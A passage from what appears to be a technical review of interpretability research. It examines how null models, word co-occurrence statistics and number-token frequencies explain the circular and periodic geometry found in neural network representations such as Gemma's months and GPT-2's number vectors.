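A null model can fit the data so closely that it leaves no structure to detect. On a ring of a thousand number tokens, the averaged kernel has 501 free values, one for each separation from 0 to 500. Its Fourier transform reproduces the measured power at all 501 frequencies, including zero, so no spike can exceed this null on average.

In the kernel from the section on lines, for example, similarity halves with each step but has a small added ripple of 0.1 × cos(2πd/10). The averaged kernel includes the ripple, so it predicts the spike at period 10. A fitted kernel that can only decay exponentially predicts a variance of 1.7 along each wave of period 10. The measured variance is 51.7, so almost all of it would count as excess under that model.

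Both comparisons are valid, but they test different claims, and neither shows what produced the ripple. Comparing the data with the exponential kernel tests whether the spike is larger than smooth decay would produce. Comparing them with the averaged kernel tests whether they contain anything beyond the average similarity at each separation, such as a special link between two particular items.

Fitting also introduces a subtler bias. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that when a researcher fits a model to the data and generates surrogates from it, the data are by construction a very likely outcome of that model. The test then rejects the null too rarely.

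Estimating the kernel on one part of the data and testing it on another reduces this bias. Storan and colleagues did this with the chorales. The raw table of chord associations has 300 free values, and averaging over transpositions and inversions leaves 19. The 19 values, fitted to 12 chorales, predicted the arrangement of chords in unseen chorales with a match of 0.892. The raw table needed about 50 chorales to do as well, so averaging removed mostly noise. With much more data, the raw table predicted slightly better, which suggests that the chords have some structure beyond the symmetry.

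### Curves in InceptionV1

The choice of null also matters for the loop that *Structuring Sparsity* found by showing rotated curves to the image-recognition network InceptionV1. The researchers trained a model to describe the network's activity as a sum of contributions from small groups of directions, called blocks. The loop came from one block of 16 directions that responded to curves of every orientation.

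Both of the paper's null models take the part of the network's response with a single cycle per turn and pass it through the same block. One of them first adds random noise, drawn independently for each of 1,800 orientations, with the same total variance as the rest of the response. The results, in percent of variance, were:

| | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
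| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null: one cycle only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null: one cycle plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The block does not create the higher frequencies, since none appear in the null without noise, where the input has only one frequency. The network's raw response also has more power at two and three cycles than the block's contribution does.

The comparison with noise is less informative than it looks, because the ratio depends on how many orientations are sampled. The paper reports that the power at two and three cycles exceeds the null by factors of 470 and 314. Noise that is independent at each orientation spreads evenly over all available frequencies, and 1,800 orientations provide about 900. With 36 orientations there would be only 18, and the same amount of noise would put about 2% at each. The factor of 470 would then fall to about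 9 without any change in the network. The paper also expresses the difference as about 1,500 standard deviations, but it used 200 noise samples, so a rank-based p-value can't be lower than 1/201.

Apart from the single-cycle wave, this null is white noise. Once that wave is removed, the null's responses to two curves 0.2 degrees apart are unrelated, which is implausible for a network that responds smoothly to images. A kernel that decays smoothly with the difference in orientation would be a stronger null, because it would also put most of the remaining power at two, three and four cycles.

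Neither null includes the statistics of the input images. Turning two curves by the same angle barely changes how much they overlap, so the pixel values are already close to translation-invariant over orientation. Thin curves overlap substantially only when their orientations are close, so their similarity kernel is narrow and its power is spread over many frequencies. A gently bent curve also nearly covers itself when turned 180 degrees about its middle, which adds power at two cycles. *Structuring Sparsity* interprets the two-cycle wave as a code for orientation that ignores direction, but the pixels may contain the same wave. Applying the same Fourier analysis to the pixel values would show how much of the 25.9% and 16.8% in the raw response the images could account for, and applying it to an untrained copy of InceptionV1 would show how the architecture changes the images' contribution.

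## What word co-occurrence predicts about a model's circles and curves

The baseline for a language model comes from text, as an image-recognition network's comes from pixel values. Karkada and colleagues build a text baseline by counting how often pairs of words occur near each other. These counts alone produce circles of months, curves of years and rough maps of places.

### From word counts to vectors

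Their text is the November 2023 English Wikipedia, which has 2.72 billion words after cleaning. The vocabulary is the 25,000 most frequent words. The method has five steps.

1. Count every pair of words up to 16 positions apart. Adjacent words add 16 to the pair's count, words two positions apart add 15, and so on down to 1.
2. Divide by the total to get P(i, j), the probability of the pair, and P(i), the overall probability of each word.
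3. Compare each pair with chance. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* M has the entries M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].
4. Find the leading eigenvectors of M for the whole vocabulary and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. A word's vector consists of its entries in these scaled eigenvectors.
5. Pick out the vectors of the items, such as the twelve months, run PCA on them, and compare the result with PCA on the language model's vectors for the same items.

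An entry of M is 0 if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often, and −2 if they never co-occur. It can't exceed 2. For ratios near 1, it almost equals the logarithm of the ratio. At 1.5 times chance, for example, M is 0.400 and the logarithm is 0.405. The logarithm is minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur, so M is easier to approximate.

The fourth step imitates word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns one fixed vector per word. Training raises the inner product x of two words' vectors when the words occur together and lowers it when the program draws the two words at random. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximate the penalty for a pair, when x is small, as

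P(i, j) · (x²/4 − x) + P(i)P(j) · (x²/4 + x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = M(i, j), so the ideal inner product of any two words' vectors is the pair's entry in M. Vectors with a few hundred features can't match all the entries of a 25,000 × 25,000 matrix. If errors on all pairs count equally, the leading eigenvectors, scaled as in step 4, give the closest fit.

Word2vec does not weight all word pairs equally, and nobody has a formula for the best vectors under general weights. The proof also uses one vector per word, whereas word2vec trains two, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. The case for applying the result to word2vec therefore rests partly on experiments with Wikipedia text, where the simplified model and the real one learned similar components and did about equally well on standard tests.

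No such proof exists for large language models. A transformer changes a word's vector at every layer based on the rest of the sentence, and it learns from whole passages, not only pairs of words. The resemblance between its vectors for the months and those derived from word counts is an empirical finding.

### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues compared the baseline with Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They gave the model phrases such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and took its vector for the last token of each phrase.

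In the Wikipedia co-occurrence counts, the average entry for two months falls with the time between them almost exactly as an exponential kernel on a ring would, except at separation zero. Positions for the months can be computed from this kernel after fitting it to the counts, without using anything from Gemma. These predicted positions form a circle in calendar order, as do the word vectors and Gemma's vectors. When each date, such as "January 1", is treated as a single word, the 365 dates trace the predicted Lissajous curves.

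The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve, with kinks in the word vectors at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that co-occurrence for those years depends on the date as well as on the separation between years.

Gemma's vectors for years depart from the baseline in a different way. The model reads each digit as a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar vectors. Two years share a last digit exactly when they are a multiple of ten years apart, so this extra similarity is translation-invariant. It should add waves with a period of ten years and shorter periods such as five. A smooth kernel fitted to the Wikipedia counts would leave these waves as excess structure, even though they come from how the model splits up numbers.

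The table of distance-based similarities for the US states, described earlier, used no word counts. The researchers set each similarity to 10 · exp(−d/20), where d is roughly the distance in degrees, and chose both constants by eye. The resulting patterns resemble those in the word vectors, the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers left out the leading component because it mostly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

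These comparisons rely mainly on plots looking alike. Agreement on the circle is a weak test, because almost any kernel that falls with distance gives points on a ring leading components that form a circle. The relative sizes of the components are a better test. Karkada and colleagues find that the theory usually predicts these sizes well but gets the overall scale wrong. They trace the error to negative eigenvalues, which make up about half of M's spectrum. When word2vec trains two vectors per word, these eigenvalues become positive in the inner products among the words' own vectors, so the inner products don't quite equal the entries of M.

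### Decoding dates and places

A *linear probe* predicts a number, such as a date, from a weighted sum of a vector's features. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to read the dates of events and the coordinates of places from the language model Llama-2. They regard representations of space and time as a necessary ingredient of a world model.

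Karkada and colleagues show that waves make this kind of decoding easy. If each item has a position x between −1 and 1, a probe that reads x from the principal components has to approximate a straight line with a sum of waves. On a ring, the sine with n cycles accounts for a share 6/(π²n²) of the variance in x, so the first sine accounts for 61%, the first five for 89% and the first ten for 94%. The error remaining after r components shrinks roughly as 1/r, or as 1/√r for positions on a two-dimensional map.

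Position is harder to recover on a ring than on a line, because x jumps from 1 back to −1 where the ring closes. On a line with the exponential kernel and σ = 1, discussed in the section on lines, the leading component alone accounts for about 95% of the variance in position. A probe can therefore date events with an R² of about 0.95 using a single slow wave, which these data would contain whatever system produced them.

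To test the prediction, Karkada and colleagues took the word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitted a probe to 60 years chosen at random, and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. When the number of components reached 60, equal to the number of fitted years, this error dropped to nearly zero, while the error on the other years rose to a sharp peak. A penalty on large weights removed this peak.

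Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied a word-vector baseline to Gurnee and Tegmark's own data on places and historical figures. The simplest version represents a name by the average of its words' fixed vectors. A stronger version uses one fixed vector per Wikipedia article, which separates places and people that share a name. On the items that have such an article vector, the probes reached these values of R²:

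| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| One vector per article (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

These figures understate Llama-2's precision. Half of its predictions fall within 758 km of the true place, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. The comparison also favours the article vectors because each is already matched to the right place or person, while Llama-2 has to identify it from the name.

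To see how much of Llama-2's geography the baseline accounts for, Barenholtz subtracted from the model's vectors everything a linear function of the word vectors could predict. This removed at most a third of the variance but cut R² for the coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing equally large random parts barely changed R².

Good decoding is also weak evidence for a smooth map. Guessing that each place is at its country's average location would give an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the true ones is only 0.35. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the fitting, every set of vectors did worse on it than always guessing that continent's average. Names from one country share a vocabulary, so similarity may drop sharply at borders as well as fading with distance. A kernel that depends only on distance would not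 capture those drops.

### The circle that survives removal

To test whether the circle depends on how often months co-occur with one another, Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months in M to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. They then computed vectors with 1,000 features from the altered matrix. The months still lay in order around a circle, and their inner products closely matched the original entries.

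Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near summer months. December and January therefore have similar rows in M even when the entry for that pair is zero.

To make this precise, suppose that each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and that its probability at time t is P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]. The function g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

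P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the separation. All the seasonal words, months included, then lie on one large ring, and their matrix is circulant. Its leading eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deleted block always has 12 × 12 = 144 entries. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, deleting it hardly turns the leading eigenvectors if there are enough other seasonal words.

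A simplified case shows how many are enough. Let the similarity of two words be the cosine of the angle between their times of year, and spread the other seasonal words evenly over the year. The months' yearly pair then has an eigenvalue of 6. If we delete the month block and rebuild the months' Gram matrix from the leading pair of eigenvectors of the whole matrix, this much of the circle returns:

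| Other seasonal words | Months' yearly eigenvalue | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.49 | 42% |
| 100 | 4.93 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 5.86 | 98% |

The vectors can't reproduce the zeros without losing the months' links to other words. The deleted block includes each month's entry with itself, and only a vector of length zero has an inner product of zero with itself. Such a vector would also have an inner product of zero with "ski". Any set of vectors must therefore compromise between the two, and the links outweigh the zeros when there are many seasonal words.

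Karkada and colleagues also built small matrices from the months and a few helper words, again without the month–month entries. Ten strongly seasonal helpers restored the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not. When the helpers were drawn from the 100 most seasonal words, the error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of helpers. It shrank more slowly with randomly chosen words.

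The seasonal words succeed partly because the researchers selected them by how strongly their vectors aligned with the circle of months. The random words are therefore better evidence that calendar information is spread through the vocabulary.

The experiment is also milder than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives the example of removing all sentences that contain two months, but the researchers edited the matrix, not the text. A sentence such as "The ski season runs from December to March" therefore still strengthened the links between "ski" and both months. Removing the sentence would have weakened those links as well as the one between the months.

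Word analogies are similarly robust. Vector arithmetic that relates "king" to "queen" as "man" to "woman" still works after researchers delete every sentence containing both words of a pair. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada et al., 2025) attributes analogies to a few large eigenvalues of the co-occurrence matrix. Many words contribute to these eigenvalues.

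A baseline restricted to the items themselves can therefore miss structure that a model inherits from its text. If a corpus rarely mentions two months together, a 12 × 12 table of counts would show no circle, and a researcher might attribute the circle in the model's representations to the model rather than to the text. It is safer to follow the five steps above, which compute eigenvectors for the whole vocabulary before selecting the items.

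### Chords, stars and trees

Moving every item on a ring one place leaves the similarities unchanged, and other sets of items have other symmetries. A *group* is a collection of such rearrangements that can be combined and undone. Storan and colleagues prove that if M stays the same under a group that can move any item to any other, the group determines how the components divide into families. Each rearrangement mixes the members of a family only with one another. These families are called irreducible representations, and on a ring they are the sine–cosine pairs. The kernel determines how much variance each family accounts for.

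They first checked the theory on the months, using 17 million words of Wikipedia. "May" occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as a typical month, and was mostly a verb, so they kept only the 3,129 occurrences that stood next to another month or had digits in the right places around them. The averaged kernel then explained 87% of the variation in M, as the previous section reported. The cosine of the angle between predicted and actual positions, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled month names and 0.90 before they filtered "may".

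The "actual" positions in this test are eigenvectors of the same matrix that supplied the kernel. A cosine of 0.96 therefore shows that the months' matrix is close to circulant, but the test does not check a prediction about a neural network.

For the 24 chords in Bach's 371 chorales, the symmetries are transposition, which moves all chords up by the same number of semitones, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. The averaged kernel's R² of 0.822 is very unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to it.

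The theory predicts two interleaved circles of equal size, one for major and one for minor chords. In the leading plane, where the cosine was 0.98, neighbours on each circle are a fifth (seven semitones) apart, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. This corresponds to a Fourier mode that completes five cycles over the twelve semitones. It leads because chords a fifth apart often occur close together in Bach; symmetry alone does not determine which frequency comes first. The cosine falls to 0.94 in the second plane and 0.80 in the third.

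ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, has the same two circles, with a cosine of 0.91 compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. But Storan and colleagues chose the layer in which this wave was strong, and they estimated the kernel from the model's own vectors. The result shows that the model has the same symmetry as the chords, but it doesn't show that counts from the chorales predict the model's geometry.

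In the third experiment, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026, *Sky sphere representation in language models*) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. In six of the models, a linear probe on the leading eight components located objects it had not been fitted to, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees at best. They asked whether co-occurrence could explain this.

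If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the principal components are *spherical harmonics*, the counterparts of Fourier modes on a sphere. Three have degree 1, five have degree 2 and seven have degree 3. The three of degree 1 together place the objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the harmonics roughly in order of degree in five of the seven models. The match of 0.92 for Mistral Large 2 in the previous section was for degree 1, where shuffled objects scored 0.12. For degree 2, the match was 0.73 and shuffled objects scored 0.17.

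The weaker match of 0.55 in the four astronomy books was well above the 0.22 for shuffled objects. However, the researchers had selected these books from 24 candidates by testing whether entries of M correlated with the cosine of the true angle between objects. That correlation is closely related to the strength of the degree-1 harmonics they later found. Shuffling the objects after selection does not correct for this, because the shuffled data were not selected by the same test. A fairer null model would involve shuffling the sky positions, repeating the selection among all 24 books, and then measuring the match.

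Chance is still unlikely to explain all four books. A 5% threshold would let through about one book in 24 by chance, and most of the correlations in the selected books were well beyond it. The selection affects the degree-2 harmonics less directly. They matched with a cosine of 0.39, slightly above the shuffles' 95th percentile of 0.35. The selection matters most for how far the result generalises. The 17 million words of Wikipedia failed the test completely, partly because names such as Mimosa and Peacock usually refer to something other than a star. Books that guide the reader from one object to its neighbour contain a map of the sky, but most astronomy books in the sample did not show one clearly enough to pass.

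The argument also applies to patterns without waves. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) study words in a tree of categories, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in the tree co-occur more often, and swapping two matching branches leaves the idealised matrix unchanged. The components then separate large branches before small ones, for example animals from plants before birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B's output weights, and conclude that such a hierarchy need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

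### What the matches can establish

The argument is that word co-occurrence counts are symmetric, that symmetric counts produce a certain geometry, and that the language model has that geometry because of the counts. The experiments test different parts of this argument.

| Items | Is the symmetry measured? | Where the predicted positions come from | What they are compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
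| Months and years, Karkada and colleagues | Yes, in Wikipedia | A kernel fitted to Wikipedia | Word vectors and Gemma 2 2B |
| US states, Karkada and colleagues | No, assumed | Distances on the map | Word vectors, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B |
| Months and chords, Storan and colleagues | Yes, in the text or chorales | The averaged matrix | Eigenvectors of the same matrix |
| Chords in ChordBERT | Yes, in the model | The model's averaged Gram matrix | The same model |
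| Stars in Mistral Large 2 | Yes, in the model | True positions in the sky | The same model |

Only the months and years in the first row connect measured word counts to a separate large language model. The other rows support individual links, so adding up the high cosines would overestimate the evidence for the whole chain.

Even a perfect match in the first row would not prove that the counts caused the model's circle, because the calendar shapes both. A model that learned about months without relying on word pairs would probably also treat January as more like February than like July, and any such kernel gives a similar plot. Irregularities would be more informative than the circle, since a shared calendar could not explain the kinks at the world wars if they appeared in a language model at the size predicted from its training text.

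The direct test would be to train two language models, one on ordinary text and one on text with the seasonal pattern removed, and see whether the second lacks the circle. Researchers would have to delete more than the joint mentions of months, because the removal experiment shows that hundreds of other words also carry the pattern.

Theory offers partial support for the last link. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, study a simplified model in which training sets the final-layer vectors freely, as if the lower layers could produce any vector. One example is the question "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?" and its versions for the other days. If the answer probabilities only shift along with the starting day, the optimal final-layer vectors and output weights have exactly circulant Gram matrices.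 Open models show approximately this pattern. The proof covers next-word probabilities, not co-occurrence within 16 words. It also doesn't cover how the lower layers compute the answer, so two networks with different algorithms could reach the same optimum.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average effect of attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between words, correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. This would help explain why co-occurrence has so much influence on the geometry of real models, at least on average.

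Individual contexts can differ from the average. For example, Gemma uses the prompt to correct "May", as described earlier. Storan and colleagues had to make the same correction by hand in a fixed table of counts. Co-occurrence can explain where the corrected "May" ends up, but not how the network chooses between the two meanings.

The geometry of the sky depends even more on context. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich replaced their questions about neighbouring objects with general phrases such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere almost vanished from the leading eight components. A single table of counts for the whole corpus gives the same geometry for every prompt. A closer baseline would count words only in passages like the prompt, much like the counts from the four selected books.

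A missing sphere does not imply that a model lacks the information either. The sphere was weakest in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When prompted directly for coordinates, that model still placed more than 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions, far more precisely than the probes located them in any of the seven models.

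## Number tokens and the periods in raw token counts

For number tokens, an even simpler baseline than word co-occurrence is the count of each number in the training text. These counts ignore the surrounding words, yet they have the same periods as the number vectors inside language models.

### The finding of 2024

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using the numbers from 0 to 520, each a single token. The tokens' vectors had Fourier spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pre-trained models had similar ones. The same network trained from scratch on addition alone lacked the spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the pre-trained model after fine-tuning on the same sums. A small GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% with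 fixed, pre-trained number vectors.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn Fourier features during pre-training and use them to add. They tested whether the model uses these features by filtering waves out of the running network. Their comparison shows that the training data affect whether the features are learned, but not which property of the data is responsible. The sums used every number from 0 to 260 equally often as an operand, unlike ordinary text, so the two datasets differed in number frequencies as well as in language.

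### Spikes without a model

Fu and the same three colleagues, joined by Mikhail Belkin, later found the spikes in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 still appeared when they left out the model and represented each number only by its frequency in the training text.

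Raw counts of number tokens have periods because people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a similar pattern in C4, a collection of web text used to train language models. It lists twelve numbers that occur at least twice as often as each of their four nearest neighbours. Nine are the multiples of ten from 20 to 100, and the others are 45, 75 and 95.

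The preference extends beyond English. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, compared the frequencies of number words up to 99 in six European languages. The log frequencies correlated at 0.97 or higher between any two languages. Frequency fell roughly as one over the square of the number, but numbers divisible by 10 were more common than their size would predict. Divisibility by 5, 3 and 2 had smaller effects, and divisibility by 7 had none.

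### The transform of a peak at every tenth number

Suppose a text contains each number from 0 to 999 once, except that multiples of ten occur 11 times. The constant part of these counts has power only at k = 0. The extra 10 occurrences at 0, 10, 20 and so on contribute

F(k) = (10/√1000) · Σ exp(−2πikm/100), with the sum running over m = 0, …, 99.

If k is a multiple of 100, every term is 1 and the power is 1,000. At any other k the terms cancel. So a single peak every ten numbers gives equal spikes at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, since it takes several waves to describe a sharp peak.

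The example is more realistic if each number ending in 5 has 4 extra occurrences and each even number has 1 extra.

| Period | Peaks at multiples of 10 | Also at numbers ending in 5 | Also at even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 360 | 360 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| 3.33 | 1,000 | 360 | 360 |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 360 | 1,210 |

The relative heights of the spikes depend on how people round. Real counts also fall steeply as numbers get larger, which adds power at low frequencies and broadens each spike.

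The periods here come from the counts of individual numbers, which happen to repeat, rather than from the translation invariance of the earlier sections, where a pair's similarity depended only on its separation. In the first version of the example, the average count is 2, so the centred count is 9 for multiples of ten and −1 for all other numbers. The inner product of 10 and 20 is therefore 81, but that of 13 and 23 is 1, although both pairs are ten apart. Averaging over each separation explains only 11% of the variation in the Gram matrix, so the check from the section on null models would correctly reject translation invariance.

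PCA of the raw token counts gives only one component, because each number has a single count. That component is a row of peaks, not a sine wave. A circle needs two dimensions, so the counts can't form a circle of last digits, even though they have a strong spike at period 10.

### How counts enter the vectors

A language model predicts the next token by taking the inner product of a vector h, which represents the context, with an output vector for every token. The model then turns these values into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose the context reveals nothing about which number comes next. The best prediction then gives each number n its overall frequency p(n), which requires

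h · e(n) = log p(n) + constant,

where e(n) is the number's output vector. Taking the Fourier transform of both sides removes the constant at every non-zero frequency. If L(k) is the transform of log p(n), then h · F(k) = L(k). An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the power at frequency k must be at least |L(k)|²/|h|². A model that has learned only how often people write each number must therefore have some power wherever the logarithms of the counts do.

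Real models store frequency in this way. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) identifies a direction in GPT-2's output vectors that correlates well with word frequency. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports that a token's position along such a direction follows the logarithm of its average predicted probability, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) also finds a token frequency direction in language models' output vectors.

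The argument applies directly to the models that Fu and colleagues trained, which use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. Some language models have separate input vectors. Spikes in those input vectors need a further explanation, such as the more frequent updates that common tokens receive during training.

### Retraining on altered text

The previous section proposed training one model on ordinary text and another on text without the suspected cause. Fu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind for numbers. They trained models with around 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token.

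In addition to measuring spikes, they fitted a linear probe, here a logistic regression, to predict the remainder of each number after division by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They tested each probe on numbers left out of the fitting and averaged 30 runs. The score is Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T).

A κ of 0 means chance-level accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy, and the paper reports κ multiplied by 100. The transformer trained on unaltered text scored 85.4 for last digits, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86.9%.

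Some changes limited what the model could see without altering the text. The researchers cut the text into short windows, or blocked attention at points halfway between numbers to limit how many numbers could interact. Other changes replaced the numbers. In one, the researchers replaced each document's numbers with a continuous stretch of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, which kept the sequences realistic but broke their link with the surrounding words. In the most drastic change, they drew every number independently from the overall frequencies.

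| Training data | κ for last digits |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No two numbers interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences from elsewhere | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn independently | Chance |

The Fourier spectrum was nearly the same in every case. Drawing the numbers independently destroys every association between a number and its context, so the number frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes. Decoding the last digit requires context, and both the surrounding words and other numbers seem to help. The experiments don't separate these influences cleanly, because preventing numbers from interacting also shortens the context around each number, which then ends halfway to the neighboring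 numbers.

None of the changes made all numbers equally common while leaving their contexts intact, so the experiments show that periodic counts are sufficient for the spikes, but not that they are necessary. The contexts probably contribute too, because a single axis for token frequency could not separate ten last digits as well as the unaltered model does. A power spectrum sums the contributions of all features, so it can't separate the effect of token frequency on a spike from that of context.

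### The same text in different networks

Fu and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed the network. They compared the transformer with Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the older long short-term memory network (LSTM), all of which carry a running summary of the text. Their simpler baselines were word2vec and PPMI, a table of how much more often words co-occur than chance predicts.

| System | κ for last digits |
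|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 |
| Word2vec | 29.3 |
| PPMI | 27.1 |
| LSTM | Near chance |
| Raw frequency | Near chance |

All had spikes at the same periods. The LSTM had more combined power at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2 than the transformer, although its last digits were almost unreadable.

The scores also depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. The three scores for recent networks come from training with Muon. With the more common AdamW, the transformer's score fell to 72.1 and Gated DeltaNet's to 69.7, while Mamba-2's rose to 80.1. The LSTM was trained only with AdamW, but the other three still did well with it, so the optimiser can't account for most of the gap between the LSTM and the others.

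A 4-layer LSTM did no better than the original 12-layer one. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the LSTM's design is at fault, not its capacity, but a smaller network can't show what a larger one would do. Their second experiment, which added *residual connections* that add each layer's input to its output, is more convincing. The LSTM's κ rose to 39 for last digits and 85 for odd and even numbers.

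### Why a spike can leave remainders unreadable

To explain the LSTM's result, Fu and colleagues sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder when divided by T. The *between-class scatter*, S_B, is the covariance matrix of the class averages. The *within-class scatter*, S_W, is the average covariance matrix of the vectors around their own class average. Both divide by the number of classes or items, without subtracting one. The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which for a covariance matrix is the total variance.

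Let Φ_T be the combined power at the harmonics of period T, the frequencies N/T, 2N/T and so on up to (T − 1)N/T, where T divides N. Then

Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N.

To see why, consider the average of a wave over all numbers with the same last digit. If the wave repeats every ten numbers, it has the same value at each of them and survives the averaging. Any other Fourier mode takes evenly spaced phases and cancels. The harmonics therefore determine the class averages, and the remaining power, apart from k = 0, goes into S_W. (A remark in the paper has Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N, but the proof has the identity the right way round.)

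In the example where multiples of ten occur 11 times, the nine harmonics have a combined power of 9,000, so the trace should be 9,000/1,000 = 9. One class has an average of 11 and the other nine have an average of 1, so the variance of the class averages is also (81 + 9)/10 = 9.

By Fu and colleagues' theorem, if Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide and a linear probe can do no better than chance. The second claim holds for a fitted logistic regression, but not for every possible threshold. For example, the values −1, −1, 2 in one class and 1, 1, −2 in the other both average zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

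The other part is that Φ_T can be arbitrarily large while linear decoding stays arbitrarily close to chance. Two invented models illustrate this. The first gives each number two features, its last digit and its number of complete tens, so 283 becomes (3, 28). The second adds these into one feature, so 283 becomes 31.

Both models have the same power at every non-zero frequency. The last digit has power only at the harmonics of period 10, and the number of tens has none there because its average is the same for every last digit. Adding the features therefore never combines waves of the same frequency. In both models, the power at period 10 is about a hundred times the power at neighbouring frequencies.

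A linear probe reads the last digit perfectly from the first model. In the second, 28, 37 and 100 all become 10, so no classifier can tell them apart. There are 109 possible sums, from 0 to 108, and numbers with the same sum all have different last digits. A classifier can therefore be right about at most one number per sum, or 109 of the 1,000 numbers. That is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

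Fu and colleagues use a general version of the second model, with A times the remainder plus B times the number of complete blocks of T. Their proof assumes B > (T − 1)A. For T = 10, the power at period 10 is then at most 23% higher than at neighbouring frequencies, which is too small to be a clear spike. Setting A = B = 1, as in the example above, gives a clear spike and the same limit on accuracy.

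With many features, what matters is whether some direction v has a large ratio of between-class to within-class variance, vᵀS_Bv/vᵀS_Wv. The largest such ratio lies between

Φ_T/(N(T − 1)λ_max) and Φ_T/(Nλ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S_W. In the LSTM, λ_max was 8,569 times λ_min, so for last digits the two limits differ by a factor of about 77,000. Its best ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's, because the periodic signal lay in directions along which numbers with the same last digit also varied a great deal. Residual connections reduced the eigenvalue ratio to 1,048.

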